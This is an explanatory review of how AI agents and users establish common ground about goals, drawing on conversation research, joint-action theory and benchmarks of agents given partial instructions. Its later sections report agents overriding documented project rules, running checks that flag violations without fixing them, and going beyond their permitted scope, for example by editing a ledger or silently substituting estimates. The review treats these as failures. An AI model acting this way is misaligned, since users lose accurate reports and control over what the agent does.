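# Establishing common ground about goals between AI agents and the people they assist

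## Common ground and how people build it

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that acts through software tools or a body as well as producing text. People direct agents in ordinary language, which leaves a lot unsaid. Someone who asks a colleague for "the usual report by Friday" relies on the colleague to know which report they mean and how polished it should be. Such short requests work because of what philosophers and psychologists call common ground, the information that both parties take to be true and take to be shared. Grounding is how they establish that one has understood the other well enough for their purpose. Most of what researchers know about grounding comes from work on conversation between people, which began decades before language models.

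Suppose a user asks an agent for the company's third-quarter report. The company's fiscal year begins in February, so the user means August to October. The agent assumes calendar quarters and gathers the figures for July to September. The user can't use the finished report, even though its title matches the request word for word and every number is correct for the months it covers.

Suppose the agent had found the fiscal calendar in a company file. Both parties would then know when the company's quarters fall, but this still wouldn't be common ground. The user doesn't know that the agent read the file, so they can't count on "third quarter" being enough. The agent has no sign that the user expects this report to follow the fiscal calendar. The fact becomes common ground once something happens that each can take as settling it for both of them, such as the agent writing "August to October,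 following the fiscal year" and the user answering "yes".

Each party has its own estimate of what the two share, and these estimates can differ. In *Contributing to Discourse*, the psychologists Clark and Schaefer (1989) took this point from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker and concluded that if one person misunderstands an utterance and neither notices, their beliefs about what they share diverge, and each later remark that builds on the error can widen the gap. In the quarterly-report case, neither party raises the meaning of "quarter" because both think it is settled.

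### Presentation and acceptance

Clark and Schaefer studied transcripts of casual British conversation and found that people looked for positive evidence that the other person had understood, in addition to fixing the problems they noticed. Most theories of discourse at the time assumed that a speaker adds to common ground simply by uttering the right sentence at the right time. Some added the condition that there be no evidence to the contrary. Clark and Schaefer thought even this condition was too weak.

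In their model, a contribution to a conversation takes two phases:

1. **Presentation.** One person presents an utterance for the partner to consider. The speaker assumes that if the partner gives evidence of a certain strength, the speaker can believe the partner understood.
2. **Acceptance.** The partner gives evidence of believing that he or she understands. The partner assumes that once the speaker registers this evidence, the speaker will believe it too.

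In one of Clark and Schaefer's examples, a man asks how much Norman gets off. His partner says "pardon", he repeats the question, and the partner says "oh, only Friday and Monday". According to Clark and Schaefer, the man only presented his question when he first spoke, and he succeeded in asking it some turns later, when he let the answer stand. The usual description is that he asked it when he first spoke. They add that if the partner had replied "about six hundred pounds a month", the answer would have revealed a misunderstanding that took several turns to clear up.

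Clark and Schaefer list five kinds of evidence of understanding, roughly from weakest to strongest. The table's right-hand column applies them to the quarterly report.

| Evidence | What the partner does | What an agent might do |
|---|---|---|
| Continued attention | Goes on attending, with no sign of trouble | Shows that it is working |
| Relevant next contribution | Starts on what should come next | Opens the sales ledger |
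| Acknowledgement | Nods, or says "uh huh" | Writes "Got it" |
| Demonstration | Shows what he or she took the speaker to mean | Writes "I'll cover July to September" |
| Display | Repeats the words verbatim | Writes "Quarterly report, third quarter" |

For goals, the top two rungs should arguably be swapped, with paraphrase above verbatim repetition. Repeating a telephone number verbatim is excellent evidence of understanding because the risk is mishearing. But when an agent repeats "third quarter", the user can't detect a misunderstanding, since the phrase fits both readings. The paraphrase that named the months would have exposed the error at once.

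If every presentation needs evidence of acceptance, and that evidence is itself a presentation, then a "yes" needs its own "yes" and the exchange would never end. Clark and Schaefer answer with a strength-of-evidence principle, which holds that people expect each round to need weaker evidence than the last. For example, one speaker gives a book number, the partner repeats it, the first says "yes", and the partner says thanks and moves on. Traum, who builds computational models of dialogue, doubts that this principle is needed to stop the regress. His working hypothesis is that an act which only refers back to an earlier one requires no acknowledgement. In practice, the two accounts differ little for an agent, because both allow it to stop confirming after a turn or two.

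### How much understanding is enough

Before moving on, people seek enough mutual understanding for their present purpose, not perfect understanding. The degree they require is called the grounding criterion. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, give the example of a man telling a woman where he lives. She sets a high criterion if she plans to drive to his house, but almost any answer will do if they are breaking the ice at a party. Similarly, a user might request a quarterly report in the same words whether they want to skim it before lunch or send it to the board, but the two uses call for different criteria.

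The parties can also set different criteria for understanding in the same exchange. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe a father who teaches a five-year-old a game and keeps testing the child's understanding long after the child is satisfied. A listener may settle for less understanding than the purpose requires. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs point out that a listener who rejects a plainly worded reference risks offending the speaker and looking incompetent, and adds steps to the conversation. All three consequences give people a reason to let something unclear pass, or even to feign understanding, and hope to understand it later.

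People limit this checking because it takes effort. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs proposed the principle of least collaborative effort, which says that partners try to minimise the total work both do to reach understanding, rather than the work of either one. It replaced older theories in which the speaker looks for the shortest adequate phrase. Speakers do things they wouldn't do if they cared only about producing such a phrase. They offer a description they suspect is inadequate, with a questioning intonation, and let the listener confirm or correct it. They also break an address into pieces and wait for a "yes" after each one.

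Speakers have good reasons for not perfecting an utterance before they say it. They may be short of time, the content may be too complex to take in at once, or they may not know what the listener needs. The last reason matters most for goals. The user in the example could have added a few words and written "fiscal third quarter, August to October", but would first have had to suspect that the agent might read the phrase differently. Someone who has worked to one fiscal calendar for ten years may not suspect that. Ruling out every such misreading in advance would take pages. It would be far less work for both if the agent stated the months in one line and the user replied "no".

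In ordinary conversation, people often check that they understand each other. Clark and Schaefer cite an analysis of the same corpus in which a new turn came after a median of 13 words. In longer turns, the listener gave an acknowledgement after a median of nine words. People would never finish if they confirmed that they understood every word, but misunderstandings could build on each other if they waited too long. An agent that receives two sentences and then works for an hour checks its understanding far less often than people do in conversation.

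### Understanding the words and missing the goal

It helps to ask at what point the quarterly request failed. Clark and Krych (2004), in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, set out four levels at which a speaker and a listener have to coordinate:

1. The listener attends to the signal.
2. The listener identifies the words and sentences.
3. The listener understands what the speaker means by them.
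4. The listener considers taking up what the speaker proposes, such as answering a question or carrying out a request.

The agent received the message, identified every word in it, and could have defined both a fiscal and a calendar quarter. It failed at level 3, which concerns what this user meant by "quarter" in this message. An agent can also fail at level 4, for example by understanding exactly which report the user wants but replying with advice on how to write one.

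Clark and Krych note that evidence of success at one level is also evidence of success at the levels below it. A sensible answer to a question shows that the listener understood it, and therefore also identified the words and heard the sound. This inference is useful with an agent, but it can also mislead. A finished report proves that the agent received the message, parsed it, and gave "third quarter" some meaning. A hurried user may read the report as proof that the agent interpreted the phrase correctly.

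People make the same kind of error with each other, usually with less serious consequences. In one conversation that Clark and Schaefer quote, a speaker asks who evaluates a property. The partner says it's whoever you ask, the surveyor for the building society. The speaker says no, and explains that the question was who decides the asking price. The partner had heard every word but misunderstood the question. Because the answer happened to name a surveyor, the speaker could see the misunderstanding and correct it in the next turn. Listeners who notice a problem themselves can ask a repair question, ranging from a bare "what?" to a query about a single name. When a listener doesn't notice, correction depends on the speaker seeing enough of the listener's interpretation to object.

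### The tangram experiment

The classic evidence that two people build understanding jointly is an experiment by Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs with eight pairs of students. The students in each pair sat on either side of an opaque screen. Each had cards showing the same 12 tangram figures, abstract black shapes that suggest people or animals without clearly depicting them. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order. The other, the matcher, started with them in a random order and had to rearrange them to match the director's. They could talk as much as they liked. Each pair did this six times, with new orders each time.

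Directors used an average of 41 words per figure on the first trial and eight on the sixth. Their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one, and the error rate across the whole experiment was only 2%. One director first described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". On the next trial the director called it, with a rising intonation, a person ice skating with two arms, and by the end just "the ice skater".

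Much of the saving came from pairs needing fewer checks. The simplest exchange, in which the director names a figure and the matcher says "okay", accounted for 18% of placements on the first trial and 84% on the last. Over the same period, the share of placements in which matchers asked the director to say more fell from 36% to 3%, and the share in which they added a detail of their own and asked the director to confirm it fell from 37% to 2%.

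The later descriptions relied mostly on what the pair had already accepted. Each placement within a trial also leaves fewer figures to tell apart, which could shorten descriptions whatever the partners have agreed, so Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs checked whether this explained the change. On the first trial, descriptions shrank by 4.6 words per position from the first position to the last. On the sixth trial they shrank by only 0.4, although the set of remaining figures ran down in the same way. Practice at describing shapes is harder to rule out from this result alone, but Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also cite earlier studies in which people who spoke into a tape recorder shortened their repeated descriptions less than people with a live partner did.

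The study included only eight pairs of Stanford undergraduates, but its general finding has held up in other settings. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) list later studies that confirmed the theory's predictions, including for partners with unequal expertise and partners with different goals. The larger limitation for this report is that the experimenters told both students what the task was, so the students had to agree on what "the ice skater" referred to but not on what they were trying to achieve. Agreeing on a goal involves shared intention as well as shared reference. Still, agreeing on a term once probably saves users and agents effort later, too. If they settle that "quarterly" means fiscal quarters, they can say "quarterly report" from then on, provided the agent retains what they settled.

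### What the medium costs

The tangram partners could hear each other and interrupt. Clark and Brennan asked what happens when people lose such resources, and described media by eight properties. The table shows how they classified face-to-face talk and email, and adds a text chat with an agent that works out of the user's sight.

| Property | Meaning | Face to face | Email | Chat with an unseen agent |
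|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copresence | Both share the same surroundings | Yes | No | No |
| Visibility | Each can see the other | Yes | No | No |
| Audibility | They communicate by speaking | Yes | No | No |
| Cotemporality | One receives roughly as the other produces | Yes | No | In quick exchanges only |
| Simultaneity | Both can send and receive at once | Yes | No | Depends on the product |
| Sequentiality | No other business comes between turns | Yes | No | Not during long tasks |
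| Reviewability | The receiver can go back over messages | No | Yes | Yes |
| Revisability | The sender can revise before sending | No | Yes | Yes |

Working with an agent is like chatting by keyboard when it answers in seconds, but more like exchanging letters when it spends an hour on a task.

Each missing property makes some way of grounding harder. Clark and Brennan name eleven costs of grounding. The speaker bears those of formulating and producing an utterance, and the listener bears those of receiving and understanding it. Both bear the rest, which include delay, changing speakers, faults and repairs. People adapt to these costs. Clark and Brennan discuss a study in which tutors taught students to assemble a pump. They report that tutors on the telephone got the student to identify a part before saying what to do with it, while tutors at a keyboard named the part and gave the instruction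 in a single message. Taking turns at a keyboard takes a lot of effort, so people put more into each turn and check understanding less often. The predicted result is more misunderstandings, each of which takes more work to repair.

An agent and its user don't share the effort of communicating equally. A language model can produce a page of text in seconds, but the user reads it no faster than before. Taking a turn in the conversation is also harder for a user who has gone to a meeting than for one who is watching the chat. If the principle of least collaborative effort applies here, most of the effort worth saving is the user's. That favours short checks on what the user wants, but it also makes skipping the check a poor choice, because a user who gets a wrong report has to read it, complain and wait again.

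Silence also becomes hard to interpret. In person, a listener's steady attention is at least weak evidence of understanding. Clark and Brennan observe that when an email gets no response, the message might never have arrived, or the recipient might have read it and chosen not to answer, or not understood it. Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* describes two people arranging to meet at a restaurant. If no reply comes, the sender may telephone. An agent that announces a plan and gets no reply is in the sender's position, because the user may have approved the plan or may not have seen it.

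Clark and Krych tested how much it helps to see a partner's work. In their experiment, a director told a builder how to assemble ten Lego models from prototypes that only the director could see. In 28 pairs, the two people could talk to each other, but for half of these pairs a low barrier hid the builder's blocks and hands from the director. In ten other pairs, the director recorded the instructions on tape and the builder worked from the recording later. Pairs with the barrier were much slower than pairs without it, and builders who worked from tape made many more errors. When directors could see the workspace, builders held up a block or poised it over a spot, and directors changed their sentences midway in response.

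A user who sends an agent off with written instructions is in a similar position to the director with the tape recorder. The agent can write back, whereas the taped director was out of reach, but this only helps if it does. Clark and Krych also mention research on people who collaborate at a distance by computer. Sharing a view of the work made them more efficient, but seeing each other's faces did not. That suggests a user would gain more from seeing a draft table with its months labelled than from a friendlier interface.

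### Whether listeners use common ground at all

Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000) argued in *Taking Perspective in Conversation* that people often don't consult common ground when they interpret each other, at least at first. Everything above assumes that they do. Participants in the study sat facing a grid of slots with objects in them. A director on the other side, who was secretly working for the experimenters, told them what to move. Some slots had a backing, so that only the participant could see inside. In one arrangement, the participant saw three candles and the director saw only the larger two. When the director said "the small candle", the director could only have meant the smaller of those two, but the hidden candle fitted the words best from the participant's side.

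Eye-tracking showed that participants looked at the hidden object almost twice as often when it fitted the instruction as when it was unrelated. They settled on the right object about 1.4 seconds later. They reached for the hidden object in 23% of the critical trials, and in most of those they picked it up and moved it. In a second experiment with 40 people, the participants hid the objects themselves, which left no doubt about what the director could see. They still reached for the hidden object in 20% of cases. Keysar and colleagues concluded that people sometimes interpret what they hear from their own point of view, then use shared knowledge to correct the mistake.

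Heller, Grodner and Tanenhaus (2008), in *The role of perspective in identifying domains of reference*, replied with a subtler design. It relied on listeners expecting "big" to describe one of a pair that differs in size. The 16 participants saw a big duck, a small duck, a big box and a small box, and heard "pick up the big duck". When both people could see everything, "big" could mean the duck or the box, so listeners had to wait for the noun. When only the listener could see the small box, the speaker had no reason to call the other box "big". A listener who ignored the speaker's view would still have to wait for the noun. Listeners began turning to the big duck before the noun could have helped them, so they were using the difference between shared and private information from the earliest moments.

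The two results conflict less than the dispute suggests. Keysar and colleagues allowed that shared knowledge might partly constrain interpretation from the start, and Heller and colleagues give good evidence that it does. The Heller results rule out the strict view that listeners ignore the speaker's perspective until something goes wrong. But the private object in Heller's experiment never matched the instruction, while the hidden candle in Keysar's matched it better than the intended one did. Most plausibly, people use common ground early but can still choose an interpretation based on private knowledge when it fits the words very well.

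Both experiments concern split-second choices among visible objects, so neither bears directly on goals, let alone on language models. Still, like the hidden candle, the calendar reading of "third quarter" fits the words perfectly but lies outside what the user has in mind. Keysar and colleagues suggest that people can rely on their egocentric shortcut because a conversational partner will usually catch the errors. The partner can only do this by seeing what the listener is doing, and the user in the example sees nothing until the report arrives.

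## What an agent and a person must agree on in joint work

People who work together usually have to settle what they are trying to do. The experimenters settled this for the tangram students. People also have to fit their parts together and notice when the arrangement has lapsed. Philosophers and computer scientists study this as joint action, in which two or more parties coordinate what they do towards a shared goal. Their theories include commitment as well as understanding, because two people can understand each other perfectly and still not be working together.

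### Plans that fit together

In 1992 the philosopher Michael Bratman set out conditions for what he called shared cooperative activity. *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity* (Hoffman, 2003) lists its three features: the partners respond to each other, are committed to the joint activity, and are committed to supporting each other in it. Each partner must also intend that they do the activity together, through subplans that mesh.

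Subplans mesh when the partners can carry all of them out together, even if the subplans differ. Suppose the user plans to put the quarterly report's main table next to last year's, which groups sales by region, while the agent plans to group sales by product. Both intend to produce the third-quarter report and may have the right months in mind, but the two plans can't both succeed. According to *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, Bratman later derived the meshing condition from a broader one, that the partners must intend to act by responding to each other's subplans as these develop. On this later version, a clash over the table does little harm if either party would adjust on discovering it.

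Partners rarely have a complete plan when they start. Barbara Grosz and Candace Sidner based their SharedPlans model on an earlier account of how one person plans. In that account, someone with a plan knows a "recipe", a set of smaller actions that together make up the whole task, and intends to carry out each of them. In 1996 Grosz and Sarit Kraus revised the model so that partners can have a shared plan while knowing only part of the recipe, and one partner can contract out an action to someone else. The revised model fits work with an agent much better. The user and the agent can commit to a report for Friday's board meeting before either has thought about how to count refunds, as long as they settle that before the totals depend on it.

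### The duty to tell a partner

Plans alone don't solve the problem of commitment. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, imagine two drivers, A and B. B doesn't know the way home, so A leads until B recognises the road. Suppose each driver simply intends to do their part as long as the other does, and both know this. If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, he has to give up the goal, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding away. Even two considerate drivers can stop cooperating because one misreads the other. B may conclude from an odd turn that A is lost and make other plans, or A may conclude that B now knows the way when B has pulled over with engine trouble.

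Levesque and colleagues' solution is a joint commitment that outlasts one partner's private discovery. Two parties are jointly committed to a goal when they mutually believe that it hasn't yet been achieved and that both want it achieved. Until they mutually believe that the goal has been achieved, can't be achieved, or has lost the reason behind it, each of them must be in one of these states:

- wanting to achieve the goal;
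- privately believing that it has been achieved, and wanting the partner to know this too;
- privately believing that it is impossible, and wanting the partner to know this too.

A partner who learns that the goal has been achieved or is impossible stops pursuing it but takes on the goal of telling the other partner. Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, extended this duty to cases where the goal no longer matters. They argued that partners accept the overhead of joint activity because it lets them share the work despite some failures and misunderstandings.

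In the report example, both the agent and the user have this duty. If the agent finds that the October accounts won't close before Friday, it has to tell the user, and it can't quietly fill the gap with estimates. If the board meeting is cancelled, the user has to tell the agent. An agent that saves a correct report to a folder the user never opens hasn't finished, because the user still doesn't know that the goal has been achieved. The agent also can't drop the task merely because it suspects that a silent user has lost interest.

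The theory assumes that partners can always reach each other eventually, which may not hold when a user has gone on holiday. Levesque and colleagues suggest building an expiry date into the reason for the commitment. For example, a user could tell the agent to drop the report if it has heard nothing by Thursday noon.

### How both sides can wrongly believe they agree

Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, extended these ideas from conversation to relay races, motorway driving, surgery and aviation. They propose that joint activity rests on a "basic compact", a usually tacit agreement to take part and to work at coordinating. People who enter it agree to give up some short-term goals of their own, to watch for lost common ground and repair it, to acknowledge signals, and to tell the others before they drop out. They must keep renewing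 the compact as the work goes on. They must also be able to predict each other's actions and to redirect each other when conditions change.

Klein and colleagues think that some loss of common ground is inevitable. One pattern turned up so often in the incidents they studied that they named it the fundamental common ground breakdown. In the quarterly-report case it runs as follows:

1. The user believes that the agent knows the company's fiscal calendar.
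2. The agent doesn't know the calendar, and doesn't know that it is supposed to.
3. The agent therefore doesn't ask about it.
4. The user takes the lack of a question as confirmation that the agent knows.

In an example from Klein and colleagues, a speaker, Gary, arranged for his colleague Dave to repeat one of his talks in Vienna. Gary asked an associate, Veronica, to send Dave "the presentation". He meant everything he had used, including the handouts for an exercise, but Veronica took it to mean the slide file. Dave confirmed that he had received the material, which made Gary more confident that all was well. They discovered the misunderstanding the day before Dave's flight, only because Gary stopped by and noticed that Dave seemed pressed for time.

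Asking a question doesn't always bring out the missing information. In a flight simulation, researchers gave an airline crew a fuel leak in one wing. The captain wondered whether the gauge was faulty. He knew a real leak would make the plane handle badly, so he asked the first officer, "Are you having any trouble?" The first officer was struggling to keep the plane level, but he was managing and assumed the others already knew about the leak, so he answered "no". The crew took another ten minutes to establish that they were losing fuel. An agent asked "any problems?" may also answer "no" honestly and leave out what the user needs to know.

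Klein and colleagues doubt that it helps to have the recipient report back what they understood. They argue that Veronica would have mentioned the missing handouts only if she had already been unsure about them, in which case she would have asked. This is a fair objection to relying on paraphrase, but it is weaker for software, because an agent can list what it is about to use or send every time, whether or not it has doubts. The only real drawback is the time the user spends reading the list. "I sent one file, the Scotland slides" might have been enough for Gary. Klein and colleagues prefer explaining the overall intent. If Veronica had known that Dave was going to run the same session as Gary, she could have worked out that he needed the exercise.

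### When the goal belongs to one party

Most of these theories describe partners with comparable standing. For example, either member of a duet can propose a different piece. An assistant can advise against a report or decline to write it, but only the person decides what the report is for. Researchers have formalised this relationship as an assistance game, in which a machine works towards a person's goal without fully knowing what that goal is.

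The agreement is therefore asymmetric. The agent's goal has to match the user's, and the user has to know what the agent will do to achieve it. Either can fail without the other. For example, an agent may understand exactly which months the user means, while the user wrongly assumes that it will check the ledger against the bank statements.

Delegation also fits the idea of joint activity only loosely. Klein and colleagues require that each party's actions depend on the other's. On their account, two researchers who each write half a paper and staple the halves together are working in parallel. A user who delegates a report to an agent and returns an hour later comes close to this. The work is joint mainly at the handovers, when the user sets the task, answers a question or reviews a draft, so most of the coordination has to happen then.

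Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, a group that includes Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, cover both directions in a catalogue of twelve problems:

| Direction | What the parties have to work out |
|---|---|
| User to agent | What to achieve; which preferences to respect; what to do differently next time |
| Agent to user | What the agent can do; what it is about to do; what it is doing now; whether it had side effects; whether it achieved the goal |
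| Both | How the user can verify the agent's behaviour; how the agent can behave consistently; how much detail to give; which past interactions to take into account |

An agent can have the details of a task and still misunderstand its goal. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, a user gives an agent a destination, preferred airlines and meeting times for a business trip. The agent takes the trip for a holiday and books scenic flights with several layovers, a resort far from the meeting and some guided tours. Bansal and colleagues based their catalogue of possible communication failures on the literature and their own experience of building agents, so it does not measure how often those failures occur.

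### Whether a language model can share an intention

Philosophers disagree about what sharing an intention takes, even between people. Gilbert (2009), in *Shared intention and personal intentions*, holds that people share an intention only when they are jointly committed to intend something "as a body". She also says that any adequate account must explain the obligations partners have to each other. This standard is hard for a language model to meet. The model can write "I promise to tell you if anything changes", but it isn't clear that it can owe anyone anything, or that a user would have grounds to rebuke it for breaking that promise.

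Bratman's account is less demanding than Gilbert's. He builds shared intention out of personal intentions that interlock in the right way, and he argues that people can act together without the obligations she describes (Bratman 2008). Levesque and colleagues likewise reduce joint commitment to the beliefs and goals of the individual members, and they invite the reader to replace "his" with "its" for robots. Their definition requires nothing of a system beyond states that work as beliefs and goals do.

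A sceptic will object that even Bratman's account requires each partner to intend that they act together, and it is disputed whether a language model intends anything. Bansal and colleagues avoid this dispute by using "common ground" to mean operational alignment, such as shared estimates of the state of the world, without suggesting that agents understand as people do.

People who disagree about whether AI agents have intentions can still want the same behaviour from them for most design purposes. A developer can test whether an agent reports a failed step, keeps to an agreed constraint for three hours, or stops when told to, without settling what, if anything, the agent intends. The disagreement matters more for responsibility. If a model can't have obligations, a user whose agent abandons a task without saying so has a complaint against the company that built or deployed the agent.

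Whether an agent shares the user's goal affects how far the user should trust it in untested situations. An agent that shares the aim of informing the board will probably mention an unexpected accounting error even if it never agreed to, while one that has only learned to sound cooperative may not. An agent's statement that it is committed to the goal is poor evidence either way, since both kinds of agent would make it.

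### What has to be shared

Klein and colleagues found that teams most need shared knowledge of their members' roles, routines, skills and goals, and of each member's "stance", such as how tired or rushed they are. The list below, which uses the quarterly report as its example, is more practical for delegated tasks.

| What must be shared | In the quarterly report | A likely failure |
|---|---|---|
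| Deliverable | One table and a half-page summary | The agent writes twelve pages |
| Purpose | The board will decide whether to drop a product | The agent breaks sales down by region only |
| Constraints | Due on Friday, no customer names | The agent lists the ten largest customers |
| Inputs | The closed ledger | The agent uses a live dashboard that still counts cancelled orders |
| Background knowledge | The third quarter runs from August to October | The agent covers July to September |
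| How far the agent may go alone | It may read the ledger and draft the report | The agent corrects a ledger entry, or emails the board |

Purpose is probably the most valuable row because it helps the agent fill in the others. An agent that knows about the board's decision can work out that it needs figures by product and that a half-page summary is better than twelve pages. Klein and colleagues recommended explaining the overall intent for the same reason.

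The limits on what the agent may do alone are harder to infer from the purpose. An agent that knows the board needs accurate figures might reasonably conclude that it should correct the ledger. The user has to say whether it may do that without approval, or the agent has to ask.

Wray, Kirk and Folsom-Kovarik (2022), in *Improving Common Ground in Human-Machine Teaming*, further divide background knowledge into facts, procedures, norms and the partners' shared history. Their setting is air defence, where an operator and a software agent jointly assign aircraft to tasks. They expect few problems with facts, because military training covers them. Norms are harder because hardly anyone writes them down. An office also has norms, such as never showing the board a figure that the finance director hasn't seen, but it has no equivalent of military training to teach them.

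Wray and colleagues propose that an agent keep separate models of what it knows, what its teammate probably knows, and what it believes they share. An agent that did this could read the fiscal calendar and still recognise that the user didn't know it had done so.

### When the user doesn't know the whole goal

Users often don't fully know what they want, which is a different problem from knowing it and not writing it down. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) describes a shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that most timed-out payments did go through and only the confirmation was lost, so a simple retry would charge those customers twice. This could happen even if the owner and the agent agreed completely on what "retry" means.

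Liu and colleagues distinguish the requirements the user states, those the agent infers, and the true requirements that the project imposes. They propose that an agent treat both the user's instructions and what it finds in the project as evidence about the true requirements. They use the term "outcome alignment" for cases where the agent satisfies the true requirements even though the user's instructions are still incomplete.

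A study of 100 real sessions between users and coding agents, averaging 17 user turns each, found that in 56% of them, the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary. Annotators judged that the agent could have inferred 52% of the useful later requirements before the user stated them. Some of the evidence for these came from errors and results that appeared during the work, so even a careful agent might not have known half of the requirements at the start.

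Liu and colleagues then built a test of 64 tasks, 40 in software engineering and 24 in research. Each task has five true requirements that a program can check, and the agent can discover all of them from files, records or experiments. The opening instruction covers at most two, and in 39% of tasks it covers none. A language model plays the user and can answer the agent's questions, but only from what the user currently understands. If the work fails, the user sees a consequence, such as a customer charged twice, and writes a new instruction. The agent can submit its work up to four times.

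For comparison, each model also attempted the same tasks once with a complete instruction. The table gives the share of tasks in which four of the eight frontier models met all five requirements.

| Model | Complete instruction | Partial instruction, first submission | Partial instruction, after four submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81.3% | 28.1% | 62.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 75.0% | 21.9% | 59.4% |
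| GPT-5.6-Sol | 64.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 60.9% | 3.1% | 23.4% |

All eight models lost between 53 and 67 percentage points on the first submission, though they could usually do the work when given complete instructions. Models told to treat the instruction as evidence met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements on their first submission than the same models told to follow it literally. Liu and colleagues had three models write a plan first, and none of them completed more tasks. The agents often stopped exploring too early and then carried out a plan that covered only part of the task.

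In an audit of 100 failed attempts, 72 failed because the agent mishandled evidence. In 25, the agent replaced a documented project rule with its own. In 21, it ran a check that printed the violation but never fixed the violation. In another ten, it acted on the user's mistaken belief even though the records contradicted it.

The models did worse on the research tasks because missing a research requirement, such as the right range of data, causes no error. The agent has to find the requirement by reading, whereas it often discovers a missed software requirement when it runs the program. The quarterly report poses the same problem as the research tasks, because an agent can cover the wrong three months without getting an error.

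The test is biased towards initiative. It checks five fixed requirements that any reasonable owner would want, so an agent isn't penalised for unrequested changes unless they break one of the five. Real users have wishes that can't be found in any log, and some would object if they asked for a retry button and the agent rewrote their payment system. When an agent's evidence conflicts with the user's request, the agent should usually show the user the evidence. The shop owner would surely want to hear about the double charges, and could then decide what to do.

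### Dialogue as part of the plan

In *Dialogue is the Plan*, İnan, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) argue that current agents have the wrong structure for this kind of exchange. Most plan privately and use language to receive instructions and report results. In the paper's opening example, one agent tells another to schedule a meeting for 2 PM and the other confirms, but neither has checked that they are in the same time zone. İnan and colleagues propose making conversation part of planning, so that the agent weighs asking the user a question against other actions, such as searching a file or running a program. They want evaluators to check both whether an agent finished the task and whether it raised an ambiguity before acting.

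Following the principle of least collaborative effort, İnan and colleagues consider some vagueness useful where misunderstandings are easy to repair, so they don't ask agents to resolve everything in advance. Their proposal is conceptual, and they report no experiments. They want the agent to check with its partner when its uncertainty about the partner's intent passes a threshold. The breakdown that Klein and colleagues describe exposes a gap in this rule. The agent that assumed calendar quarters wasn't uncertain, so it would not have checked.

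Their suggestion about memory would help more in that case. They want agents to store private inferences separately from what both parties have accepted, and to add something to the shared record only after one party has presented it and the other has accepted it. Such an agent would hold "July to September" as its own assumption until the user agreed to it. It could then list its unconfirmed assumptions for the user before starting on the figures, including those that seemed certain.

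## How much today's assistants check understanding

Most assistants seldom check what a person means before acting, though the rate varies with the product, the task and what counts as a check. Researchers have counted questions in role-played conversations, chat logs and coding sessions, and have paired people with language models in matching games. Models have changed quickly since 2023, so a rate measured then is weak evidence about an agent in late 2026.

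### How far early models fell short of people

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, counted three kinds of remark that people use to build common ground:

- a clarification question, which checks what the other person meant;
- a follow-up question, which asks for more about something the listener has already understood;
- an acknowledgement, such as "I see".

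Clarification questions and follow-up questions are easy to confuse. One suggested test is to put "OK" in front of the question. "OK, do you mean fiscal quarters?" sounds odd, so it is probably a clarification, whereas "OK, who will read the report?" sounds natural, so it is a follow-up.

The researchers took 100 conversations from each of three collections: emotional support, English lessons, and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. In each conversation, one person acted as a kind of expert. For each of the expert's messages, the researchers gave GPT-3.5, which then powered ChatGPT, the conversation so far and had it write its own version. GPT-4 then labelled both versions. The table shows the percentage of messages that contained each act.

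| Act | Emotional support: people / GPT-3.5 | English lessons: people / GPT-3.5 | Persuasion: people / GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up | 27.9 / 10.8 | 12.0 / 11.6 | 8.2 / 1.7 |
| Acknowledgement | 12.9 / 1.1 | 16.6 / 5.7 | 6.1 / 1.8 |
| Clarification | 3.1 / 0 | 3.8 / 0.6 | 0.3 / 0 |

On average, GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain one of these acts, though the model asked about as many follow-up questions as the English teachers did. People rarely clarified either, and even the teachers did so in fewer than one message in 25. An assistant that questioned every request would therefore be further from human practice than one that asked nothing.

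Shaikh and colleagues measured whether the model asked at the same points as people, using a score where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The model averaged about 0.11 for follow-ups and acknowledgements and almost exactly 0 for clarifications. A prompt intended to fix the problem raised follow-ups in the emotional-support conversations from 11% to 42% of messages, well above the human rate. Clarifications rose only to 1.2%, and their timing still matched people's no better than chance.

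They also concluded that preference training, which adjusts a model towards the responses people rate highly, erodes grounding, but their results for an open model from Mistral are mixed. In the emotional-support conversations, preference training cut the model's follow-ups from 20% to 16% of messages but raised its acknowledgements from 12% to 19%.

### What chat logs show

Role-played therapy is very different from ordinary use, so Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied logs of real chatbot conversations in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*. The logs came from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI models, and from Microsoft's Bing Chat. For comparison, they used MultiWOZ, a dataset of conversations in which a person plays the assistant.

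In the chatbot logs, users asked for clarification in 6% of their turns and the models in 2%, which is the basis for the paper's statement that models were three times less likely than humans to clarify. But this compares users with assistants, so it doesn't show that a person in the chatbot's place would have asked three times as often. The human assistants in MultiWOZ also asked for clarification in only 2% of their turns, though they may have had less to ask about, because MultiWOZ consists largely of bookings and enquiries with a fixed set of details to fill in. Shaikh and colleagues warn that differences between the tasks make direct comparison difficult.

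The evidence on follow-up questions is stronger. Chatbot users asked 15.6 times as many as the models did, while in MultiWOZ the users asked only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. Instead of asking, the models tended to give more than the user had reasonably requested, doing so in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. Covering several interpretations can make a question unnecessary, but the user then has to find the part that applies.

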